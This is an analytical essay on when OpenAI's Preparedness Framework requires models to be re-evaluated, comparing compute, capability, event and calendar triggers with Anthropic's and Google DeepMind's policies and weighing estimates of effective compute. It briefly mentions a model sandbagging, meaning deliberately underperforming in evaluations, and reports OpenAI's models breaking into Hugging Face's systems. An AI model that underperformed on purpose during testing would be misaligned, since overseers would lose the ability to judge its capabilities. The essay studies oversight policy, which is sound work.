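# When OpenAI must re-evaluate a model: re-assessment triggers in the Preparedness Framework, 2023 beta to 2025 revision

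## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and why models are re-evaluated

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests its AI models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and uses the results to decide what protections each model needs. The current version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the term "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Other policies cover lesser harms, such as bad tax advice.

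Models and the ways people use them change after OpenAI tests them, so earlier results may no longer show what someone can do with a model. The Preparedness Framework therefore sets re-assessment triggers, which are conditions that oblige OpenAI to test a model again. In 2023, OpenAI tied repeat tests to changes in capability and also required them after any more-than-twofold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). In 2025, it dropped the compute rule, and re-testing now depends on whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address.

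### A company policy, twice written

The framework is OpenAI's own policy, not a law, and OpenAI can amend it. Nothing in the current text lets an outside body order a test. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. An employee who suspects a breach can report it through an internal channel.

OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It wrote the document to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practice goes beyond what the law requires.

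The main dates are these:

- **18 December 2023.** OpenAI (2023) publishes the Preparedness Framework as a beta.
- **15 April 2025.** Version 2 replaces the beta.
- **18 August 2026.** OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework again.

Accounts of the third step differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company as "rewriting" a document that mostly dates back to 2023. That date fits some of the danger thresholds, which OpenAI carried over from the beta with modest edits, but not the rules on when to test, which it replaced in 2025. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses the milder verb "evolve", but also acknowledges that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two events prompted the announcement. OpenAI's models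 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the framework's top level of cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing thresholds.

### Who decides

The beta divided the work among four bodies. The Preparedness team designed and ran the tests, kept a running record of risk levels called the Scorecard, and sent the other three a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members came from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designated, made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it.

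Most of this remains in version 2. Its list of responsibilities has no separate entry for the Preparedness team, although the Frontier Governance Framework still mentions a Head of Preparedness. The SAG reviews the test results for every model the policy covers. It also decides whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear. This may be its most important power for repeat testing, since coverage will be unclear for many updates to existing models.

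The SAG is not very independent of OpenAI's leadership. The leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms that the leadership may renew. Both versions of the framework also allow the leadership to decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster".

Board oversight has become stronger since 2023. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, the board's Safety and Security Committee dates from May 2024. That September, the company made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee, along with the full board, has the authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Neither document gives the committee a specific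 role in calling for re-evaluation. The board could presumably still obtain one through its general power to impose a different course of action.

### What OpenAI tests, and how

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help someone else do it. For biological weapons, OpenAI describes tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI also tests how well the model uses tools, for example to order precursor materials online.

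Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. If a tester asks a released model how to make a nerve agent, it will probably refuse, and the tester will learn very little about what it knows. So OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best scaffolding it has, meaning software around the model that lets it run code, keep notes or retry a failed step. Under the beta, OpenAI also committed to testing fine-tuned versions, which are models with extra training for one particular kind of misuse.

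OpenAI can test a model before training ends by evaluating checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Both versions of the framework provide for these tests, but on different terms.

The time and money a test takes also affect how often anyone will repeat it. Version 2 has two kinds of evaluation. Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI sets in advance the score that suggests a model may have become dangerous. Deep dives are slower studies that check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. For example, experts might try to extract harmful help from the model, or an outside group might run a wet-lab study. A rule that requires frequent re-testing will in practice mean frequent automated testing, because wet-lab studies are too slow and expensive to repeat every fortnight.

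OpenAI groups its findings by risk category. The beta had four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Version 2 tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Within each category, a threshold describes the ability at which OpenAI's obligations change. For instance, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Test scores are only proxies for this ability, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges from all the evidence whether a model has crossed the threshold.

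### What each level permits or requires

The beta had four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI was to score a model both without its safety measures (pre-mitigation risk) and with them (post-mitigation risk). OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation risk was Low or Medium. It could keep developing a model at High, but not one at Critical. Version 2 keeps only the High and Critical levels. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security controls during development. A model at Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

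An out-of-date result is therefore a practical problem. If OpenAI believes a model is below the High threshold but the model has since crossed it, the safeguards for High may be missing even if everyone followed the policy in good faith.

### Why a result goes stale

A test result describes one version of a model, with certain tools around it, on the day of the test. Further training is the obvious way for that result to become outdated. This used to mean a long and expensive training run that nobody could overlook, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, noted that advances in reasoning now let the company improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". The Frontier Governance Framework also says that further post-training, the shorter stage after the main run, can undermine an earlier finding.

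When customers can fine-tune a model, OpenAI no longer controls all of its training. Customers may weaken the model's refusals or give it specialist skills, intentionally or not. Version 2 counts enabling fine-tuning on an existing model among the changes that can mean its earlier reports no longer apply.

New tools can matter as much as new training. A model that only writes text can describe an attack on a computer network, but with a command line and some scaffolding, it may be able to attempt one. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a result from a model without tools is weak evidence of whether the model would meet it.

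Wider access changes who can use a model and what they can do to it, even though the model itself stays the same. If OpenAI publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it without OpenAI's oversight. Version 2 calls for elicitation that fits the expected level of access, including fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. A test that was sound for a model on OpenAI's servers could therefore be too weak for the same model once people can download it.

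A model can sometimes pass a task it failed a year earlier, with no change to its weights, because testers have found better prompts and scaffolds. In version 2, OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It commits to following new techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed", but sets no date or measurable condition for doing so. A model might also underperform on purpose during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI lists this as an area for further research.

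Tests also become outdated. When OpenAI assessed Astra in 2026, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score was not conclusive, because a model may have seen publicly known flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was worried about this contamination and built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed more recently. Astra did well on those too. OpenAI's official assessment of Astra changed over the same weeks. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

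### Four kinds of trigger

OpenAI cannot repeat every test after every change, so a re-testing rule needs a trigger. The trigger can be based on the inputs to a model, the model's measured outputs, events, or the calendar.

*Inputs* here means compute. OpenAI knows how much compute it has used on a model without running any evaluations, so a compute trigger can apply before anyone suspects that the model has become dangerous. The trigger is also fairly hard to dispute, at least if everyone agrees on how to measure compute. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and a worse one when a little extra training can produce large gains.

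A trigger based on *outputs* depends directly on what the model can do. The beta's general standard was a trigger of this kind, since it said OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". This standard targets the right thing, but it is somewhat circular, because someone has to measure the model to find out that it needs measuring. Automated tests that take little effort to run reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they can show a jump that calls for a closer look only if the jump is in something they cover.

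*Events* include the release of a model, a new feature, a change in who has access, or a serious incident. Version 2 relies mainly on new or updated deployments, which are hard to miss and come when the company already has a decision to make. But a model in development can go for months without such an event, unless the rule also counts internal use or particular stages of training.

A *calendar* trigger applies even if no one has noticed a change in the model. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it does not necessarily have to test them. The dates are fixed regardless of changes to the model, so one may fall a week before a major update.

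These rules can require re-evaluation at different times, or not at all. Suppose OpenAI gives a released model six weeks of post-training, using a small fraction of the original compute, and the model becomes much better at finding software flaws. The company uses the new version internally for three months and then releases it. A rule based on doubling compute would never apply. A rule based on capability would apply as soon as somebody ran the cyber tests, and a rule based on public release would apply only after the three months of internal use. A six-monthly evaluation could fall before, during or after those months. If OpenAI instead left the original model unchanged and published its weights, compute and measured capability would stay the same, and only a rule based on events would prompt a new test.

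Real policies combine different kinds of triggers. OpenAI's 2023 beta used both capability and compute to decide when to test a model, but it gave a number only for the compute trigger.

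## When the 2023 beta required new evaluations

The compute trigger in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appears in a passage on pre-mitigation risk, meaning how dangerous a model is without its safety measures. OpenAI commits to running its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. It adds that this "would include" any time there is a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The beta does not define these terms, so when a new evaluation is required depends heavily on how one interprets them.

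### Reading the rule clause by clause

OpenAI's broadest duty is to test often enough to notice any real change in what a model can do. Presumably a change can count even if the model stays at the same risk level, because a model can improve a lot within one level. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI rates a model Medium if it makes attackers much more productive at key tasks. The model reaches High only when it can develop high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carry out such an attack from a detailed plan. OpenAI would miss any improvement between those two points if it waited for a change of level before testing.

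The word "include" also means that more than doubling effective compute is enough to require a test, but isn't necessary. If a model became noticeably better at biology after a 1.3x increase, the general duty would still apply. So the twofold figure sets a minimum amount of testing. I suspect such a minimum easily becomes the whole rule in practice, since it is the only part anyone can check against a number.

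An untrained model has no abilities to measure, so testing "before" training probably meant testing a model that OpenAI was about to train further, or the predecessor of a new one. This would give OpenAI earlier results for comparison.

All three of these times refer to training. Release matters more in other developers' policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the typical times as before deployment, during training and after deployment. Under the beta's sentence, a release alone did not require a new evaluation. OpenAI needed an acceptable post-mitigation score before deployment, but it could in principle rely on an earlier score if it had seen no change since.

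The beta's passage on post-mitigation tests sets no separate schedule for them. Since OpenAI promised to run the same evaluations before and after mitigation, the natural reading is that a doubling of effective compute calls for both sets of tests. Halfway through a training run, though, there may be no mitigations to test yet.

Taken literally, ">2x" excludes an increase of exactly twofold, and one of OpenAI's own examples is exactly twofold. Under the beta, a model reaches the Critical level for autonomy if, for instance, it can find and validate a 2x improvement in compute efficiency by itself. If OpenAI used that discovery in a new training run of the same size, effective compute would exactly double, and the compute trigger would not apply. I doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have relied on this, and the discovery would also look very much like a "major algorithmic breakthrough", which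 is a separate trigger.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning for that second trigger two months earlier in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit. It said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", which Anthropic used for a similar document, because it wanted its policy to also cover dramatic increases in capability that could occur without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms.

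The breakthrough clause overlaps with effective compute, which already accounts for better methods. It is probably most useful when researchers can't easily convert a gain into an amount of compute. But OpenAI gives no test for what makes an advance "major", and a series of modest improvements could produce the same gain without a breakthrough.

OpenAI also published a shorter summary of the beta on its website. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes it as promising evaluations of all frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". This rule is simpler than the one in the full document. The word "every" makes it clear that the tests repeat, only a twofold increase is needed, and breakthroughs are not mentioned.

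The biggest difference is the summary's phrase "during training runs", which ties the compute trigger to a single run and makes it less clear whether the rule would cover an increase from one finished model to the next. The full document has no such limit. The two texts don't contradict each other, since both present the compute rule as one case among others, but people who read only the summary could get a different idea of when OpenAI had to test.

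### Other reasons to test

In the beta, OpenAI also promised "periodic evaluations" during training, for example of checkpoints, in addition to those required by the compute rule, but it did not specify how often they would take place.

The Preparedness team's monthly report is the closest thing in the beta to a calendar trigger. The team must write the report but need not run a test for it, and the SAG chair, OpenAI's leadership or the board could change the interval. One of the beta's two example scenarios describes the team carrying out "regular monthly evaluations" of a model with and without its safety measures. The example does not commit OpenAI to monthly tests, but it suggests that OpenAI expected tests to be about as frequent as reports.

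Evidence from real use could also prompt new tests. OpenAI planned to monitor misuse of its released models and to consider it, along with findings from outside red-teamers, when updating the Scorecard. For persuasion, the Scorecard template gave the examples of the share of users who use the model for political persuasion and whether any electoral campaigns rely on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set no level of misuse that would automatically require a new evaluation, and said only that monitoring would inform updates to its tests "as necessary".

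Independent auditors were to check the Scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The SAG would set the schedule, and OpenAI's leadership or the board could also request an audit. Reproducing the results would in effect mean testing the model again, so a board request could lead to a repeat test, but it did not guarantee one because the auditors could review the methods instead.

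The beta's restrictions applied both to models that reached High or Critical risk and to models that OpenAI expected to reach those levels, so a forecast could have consequences before anyone ran a test. If OpenAI forecast High risk, for example, it had to strengthen its security by the time the model reached that level. This gave the company a reason to keep its forecasts current, and a forecast could change for reasons unrelated to compute.

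In one of the beta's example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and updates its estimates of how capability grows with scale. It expects cybersecurity risk to reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The team asks for the fast-track process, which the beta reserves for severe risks that develop quickly. The SAG and the CEO accept the evidence, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has measures in place to keep the risk at High or below. OpenAI then tests every month whether those measures are sufficient.

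This scenario involves no twofold increase in effective compute. Whether a prompting technique counts as an algorithmic breakthrough is debatable, since it changes how people use a model rather than how the company trains it. The general duty would apply either way, because the technique reveals a capability that the earlier tests missed.

The scenario covers only the new model, but the technique would presumably also work on models OpenAI had already released, and outsiders could discover it too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), published three months before the beta, addressed this problem directly. If Anthropic learned that it had underestimated a deployed model, and that the model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

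### How far apart the tests could be

A twofold rule sounds strict, but it still allows a lot of training between tests. Suppose a developer tests a model after using an amount of compute C, and tests it again when the total reaches k times C. The training between the tests has used kC − C. As a share of the total, that is:

(kC − C) / kC = 1 − 1/k

The share is 50% with k = 2, 75% with k = 4, and about 83% with k = 6. If the run ends just before the next test is due, almost that share of the training has happened since the last test. The calculation assumes that the developer doesn't change its methods during the run, so effective compute grows at the same rate as actual compute.

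If a training run lasts 100 days and uses the same amount of compute each day, the last test before the end could be on day 50 under a twofold rule, with earlier tests on about days 25, 12 and 6. It could be on day 25 under a fourfold rule and on about day 17 under a sixfold rule. Under all three rules, tests are frequent early on, when the model is weak, and grow further apart as it becomes more capable.

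The beta also calls for tests after training, so OpenAI should not have been able to release the finished model without testing it. The danger is that, for up to 50 days in this example, OpenAI would have a model that might have crossed a threshold while still using the security measures it had chosen for a weaker model.

Slow tests would add to the problem. If the evaluations begun on day 50 took 20 days and training continued, the results would apply to a model trained with only about 71% of the current model's compute. The beta sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and doesn't require OpenAI to pause training during one.

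### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

Before OpenAI used a compute multiple, Anthropic had committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

Google DeepMind announced its own policy on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). In the policy itself, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Stein-Perlman points out in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that this wording does not commit the company to doing so.

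| Policy | Compute multiple | Maximum share of a run between tests | Time limit for tests | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 75% | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | About 50% | None | None stated |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x (aim) | 83% | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x |

By the rough estimate in Google's document, a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. If the same relationship holds for smaller steps, a doubling of effective compute corresponds to a model only 1.3 to 1.4 times larger. OpenAI had set itself a demanding schedule, especially as it also promised to test fine-tuned versions.

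Anthropic said it did not test more often because developers train models in discrete sizes, evaluating a model in the middle of training takes effort, and serious tests probably need fine-tuning, which makes them slow. But it suggested that more dangerous models might warrant a test at every 2x increase.

A schedule's safety depends on both the multiple and the safety buffer. Anthropic and Google planned for this buffer by designing their tests to warn them before a model reached the level of capability that worried them. Suppose a model in training at Anthropic narrowly avoids setting off the warning. If the 6x buffer is accurate, the model would reach the dangerous level at about 6x its current effective compute. When Anthropic tests it again after a 4x increase, it will be 1.5x away. Google's interval and buffer were both 6x, so a model could reach the dangerous level just as the next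 test took place.

OpenAI's beta had no such buffer. A model just below High at one test could have twice the effective compute needed for High by the next. The forecasts might have given OpenAI the same kind of advance warning, but OpenAI did not promise how early the warning would come. Buffers are uncertain too. Anthropic said it had "aimed" for 6x, and nobody could be sure how much more capable a given amount of extra compute would make a model.

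The time limits could also matter more than the multiples. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would double about every 3.8 months, and would take 7.6 months to grow fourfold and 9.8 months to grow sixfold. A three-month limit would therefore trigger tests more often than any of the multiples, including OpenAI's.

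Compute grows much faster within a single large training run, so the multiples matter more. In the 100-day example, the final fourfold increase takes 75 days and the final sixfold increase takes 83, and both would be complete before a three-month deadline.

Anthropic no longer times its assessments by compute. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, with evaluation results for each. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days of that conclusion. These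 deadlines apply to the reports, not to the tests. "Significantly more capable" leaves about as much to the company's judgement as OpenAI's "non-trivial capability change" did.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes the higher security standard for misuse risks but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Outsiders would therefore have trouble checking whether the company had tested a model when it should have.

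### More than twofold compared with what?

The calculations above assume that the count starts again after each test, but OpenAI does not specify in the beta whether an increase is measured from the last model it tested, the last model it released or some earlier point in the same training run.

This leaves a gap if OpenAI measures each increase from its latest release. Suppose it releases a model, then a second with 1.8 times the effective compute, then a third with 1.8 times the effective compute of the second. The third model has 3.24 times the effective compute of the first, but neither step is more than twofold, so the compute trigger doesn't apply. After two more releases like this, the total increase would be about 10.5x, and the trigger still wouldn't have applied.

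If OpenAI instead measured from the last model it had tested, and had tested only the original, the 3.24x increase would require an evaluation of the third model. Measuring from the start of a training run doesn't work, because the starting amount is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. OpenAI would have to choose a first checkpoint to test, and the beta has no rule for that choice.

The general duty would probably close much of this gap in practice. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a 3.24x increase had produced no "non-trivial capability change", and it might have tested the second model for the same reason. But the decision to test would then depend on someone's judgement about capability again.

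Anthropic chose a clearer starting point when it rewrote its policy in October 2024. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic would carry out a new comprehensive assessment if effective compute had increased more than 4x, or six months had passed, since the last one. Smaller increases count together under this rule. Three successive increases of 1.8x make about 5.8x, so the third would require a new assessment.

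According to the same discussion, Anthropic's rule also had a weakness, because the company promised to make these checks only "routinely". If it checked late, the assessment would also be late. A commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been firmer. Still, the words "since the last comprehensive assessment" settle a question that OpenAI left open, and a similar phrase in the beta would have settled it there too.

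### First reactions

Three days after OpenAI published the beta, Mowshowitz called evaluation at every doubling "great" and compared it favourably with Anthropic's fourfold interval. He also wanted OpenAI to commit to publishing the resulting reports.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which the AI safety organisation SaferAI submitted to OpenAI as feedback, also described the shorter interval as a substantial improvement, arguing that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly. It cited research by Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, fully emerged over a 5x increase in compute. SaferAI reasoned that if that was possible, a model's risks could change over an increase of 3x or less, and a 4x interval might be unsafe.

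The in-context learning example is weaker evidence for SaferAI's conclusion than it may seem. A change that takes a 5x increase can't fit between two tests that are 4x apart, so Anthropic would have tested the model at least once while the ability was emerging. OpenAI, testing at every doubling, would have tested it at least twice. A change over a 3x increase would be better evidence, since it could happen entirely between two of Anthropic's tests but not between two of OpenAI's. If an ability emerged within a single doubling, both companies could miss it until the next test. Comparing only the multiples favors OpenAI, because Anthropic also had a three-month limit and a safety buffer.

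Mowshowitz doubted that any small team could elicit everything a model was capable of, since people online would inevitably find more after release. More frequent testing wouldn't solve this, so he wanted OpenAI to set its thresholds with a margin for what its testers had missed.

Mowshowitz also objected to waiting until a model reached Critical before restricting its development, because OpenAI would by then already have a model at its highest level of risk. He thought OpenAI should stop earlier, when there was a substantial risk that the model would reach Critical before the next checkpoint. The longer the interval between tests, the earlier it would have to stop. He also thought the High and Critical thresholds were often remarkably close together. If less than a doubling separates them, a model could be below High at one test and above Critical at the next, before OpenAI had put protections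 in place for either level.

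## Effective compute and what it fails to measure

Effective compute is physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training run, multiplied by an efficiency factor. The factor measures how much more the developer gets out of each operation than an older reference method would. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, the factor is 2, and a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

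The figure therefore has meaning only relative to a reference method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the compute used to train models in 2018 with the compute needed to scale up 2012 models to the same capabilities. It estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times over those six years. Physical compute grew 300,000 times, and better methods accounted for the remaining factor of 25.

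OpenAI based the beta's twofold rule on effective compute, but didn't name a reference method or say how to estimate the efficiency factor. It can count the operations in its own training runs fairly precisely, but the efficiency factor is much harder to measure, and published estimates of its growth rate differ by more than tenfold.

### Estimating the efficiency factor

The most direct approach is to train a model with the older method and a known amount of compute, C, then find out how little compute the new method needs to match it. If the new method needs C/f, f is the "compute-equivalent gain". Researchers judge whether two models match by comparing their scores on a standard test, called a benchmark, or their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments of this kind on a scaled-down version of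 GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In these experiments, a gain of 2 meant reaching the same loss with half the compute.

Experiments like this are usually too expensive to run on large models, and the gain can change with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. The study compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer was 6.3x as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000x, but the largest experiments used only about 10^18. A factor that OpenAI measured on a small trial model could therefore be badly wrong for the large model it wanted to test.

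The alternative is to work backwards from models that companies have already released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then related that score, S, to training compute, F:

S = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of better methods with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by:

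exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

So the central estimate is a gain of 6x a year. It depends heavily on k, which the researchers could estimate from only a few models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives about 4x a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family about 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

Some other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. It covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about 3x, but from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The cost of running a model is different from the cost of training one, so the two results support each other less than they seem to. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress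 (v2)* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x in 2025.

The high-end estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks how the least training compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. A weighted average of these trends gave about 60x a year. Epoch AI's literature survey lists a lower median of 16x for the same work, and an overall guess of 20x.

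The word "catch-up" in the title matters because better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible, a point made in *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation. A smaller company, for example, can copy techniques or learn from a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI's rule was mainly about models that might do something new, so 60x is probably too high for that purpose.

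In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Unlike most of the estimates, his is meant to include post-training. He added that his number might change from day to day.

### How many tests the estimate adds

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5x the physical compute of its last one, using methods that are 3x as efficient. The new model's effective compute is 5 × 3 = 15 times that of the last model. That is three full doublings (2x, 4x and 8x), with the fourth not reached until 16x. If the developer has to test at each doubling, counting from the last model, it has to run three tests.

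The result changes with the efficiency estimate:

| Efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Effective compute | Completed doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Low end for Ho and colleagues | 5x | 2 |
| 2x | Low end for Epoch AI | 10x | 3 |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 15x | 3 |
| 6x | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 30x | 4 |
| 10x | Best guess of Epoch AI | 50x | 5 |
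| 60x | MIRI | 300x | 8 |

The developer might have to run two tests or eight for the same training run. A small difference can also add a test. At 3.3x instead of 3x, effective compute would rise 16.5x, and the developer would have to run a fourth test.

The estimate also changes when the tests take place. If the developer settles on its methods before the run begins, the new model has the full efficiency gain from the start. With a factor of 3, the tests then come 13%, 27% and 53% of the way through the run. With a factor of 2, there are still three tests, but they come at 20%, 40% and 80%. With a factor of 10, there are five, four of them in the first third of the run and the last at 64%. A higher estimate can therefore add tests, but the last one may come earlier in the run.

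### Reasoning training

Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers.

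In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training and adds $2 million of reasoning training. This increases training compute by 10%, yet the model performs about as well as one that had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the older approach. The increase in physical compute is far too small to trigger a new test, but the performance gain is equivalent to about a tenfold increase, or three completed doublings.

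The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about 9x. The reasoning models it studied had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

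These numbers are uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed every pairing of a reasoning model with its predecessor, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. On about a tenth of the benchmarks, reasoning models showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in areas such as maths and programming, where a computer can check an answer. A compute count may therefore be especially misleading for cybersecurity, where it's often easy to check whether an attack on a test system worked.

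Post-training compute can also grow a great deal before total compute reaches the beta's limit. If a model has 100 units of pre-training compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200. Post-training has then grown 100x, but the total has grown only 1.98x, just under the limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of training tenfold every four months, so the hundredfold increase could happen in eight months.

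Another tenfold increase would bring the total to 1,100 units, which is several doublings at once. The problem is therefore worst while a new kind of training still uses little compute, which may also be when developers know least about what it can do.

### Gains without a larger training run

A reasoning model also does more computation each time it answers a question, and none of this counts as training compute. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking, and attributed the improvement about equally to reasoning training and to longer thinking. Since the two gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2x each. Letting a finished model think for longer could then improve it more than doubling its training compute would. Extended thinking also made the newer model's answers 10 to 20 times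 longer, and the user pays for the added length.

Tools and scaffolding can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's survey lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single post-training innovation usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Even a fivefold increase includes two full doublings.

In 2024, many people expected these gains to stay modest compared with those from larger training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considered post-training improvements unlikely to let models "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training. It suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements with a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude. The gain from o1 would have used up nearly all of that buffer in one step, though it doesn't clearly refute the prediction, which was about larger gaps.

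Distillation causes a different problem because a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one is far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A developer that counts only the small model's training run will record a large drop in compute even though capability has barely changed.

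The small model's low compute count may be harmless if the developer has already tested the teacher thoroughly. If it hasn't, or if it gives the small model further training in a dangerous field, the low count is misleading. The developer could include the teacher's compute, but then a modest model might appear to have enormous effective compute. The same question of whether to count the larger model's compute comes up when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one.

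### Measuring performance instead

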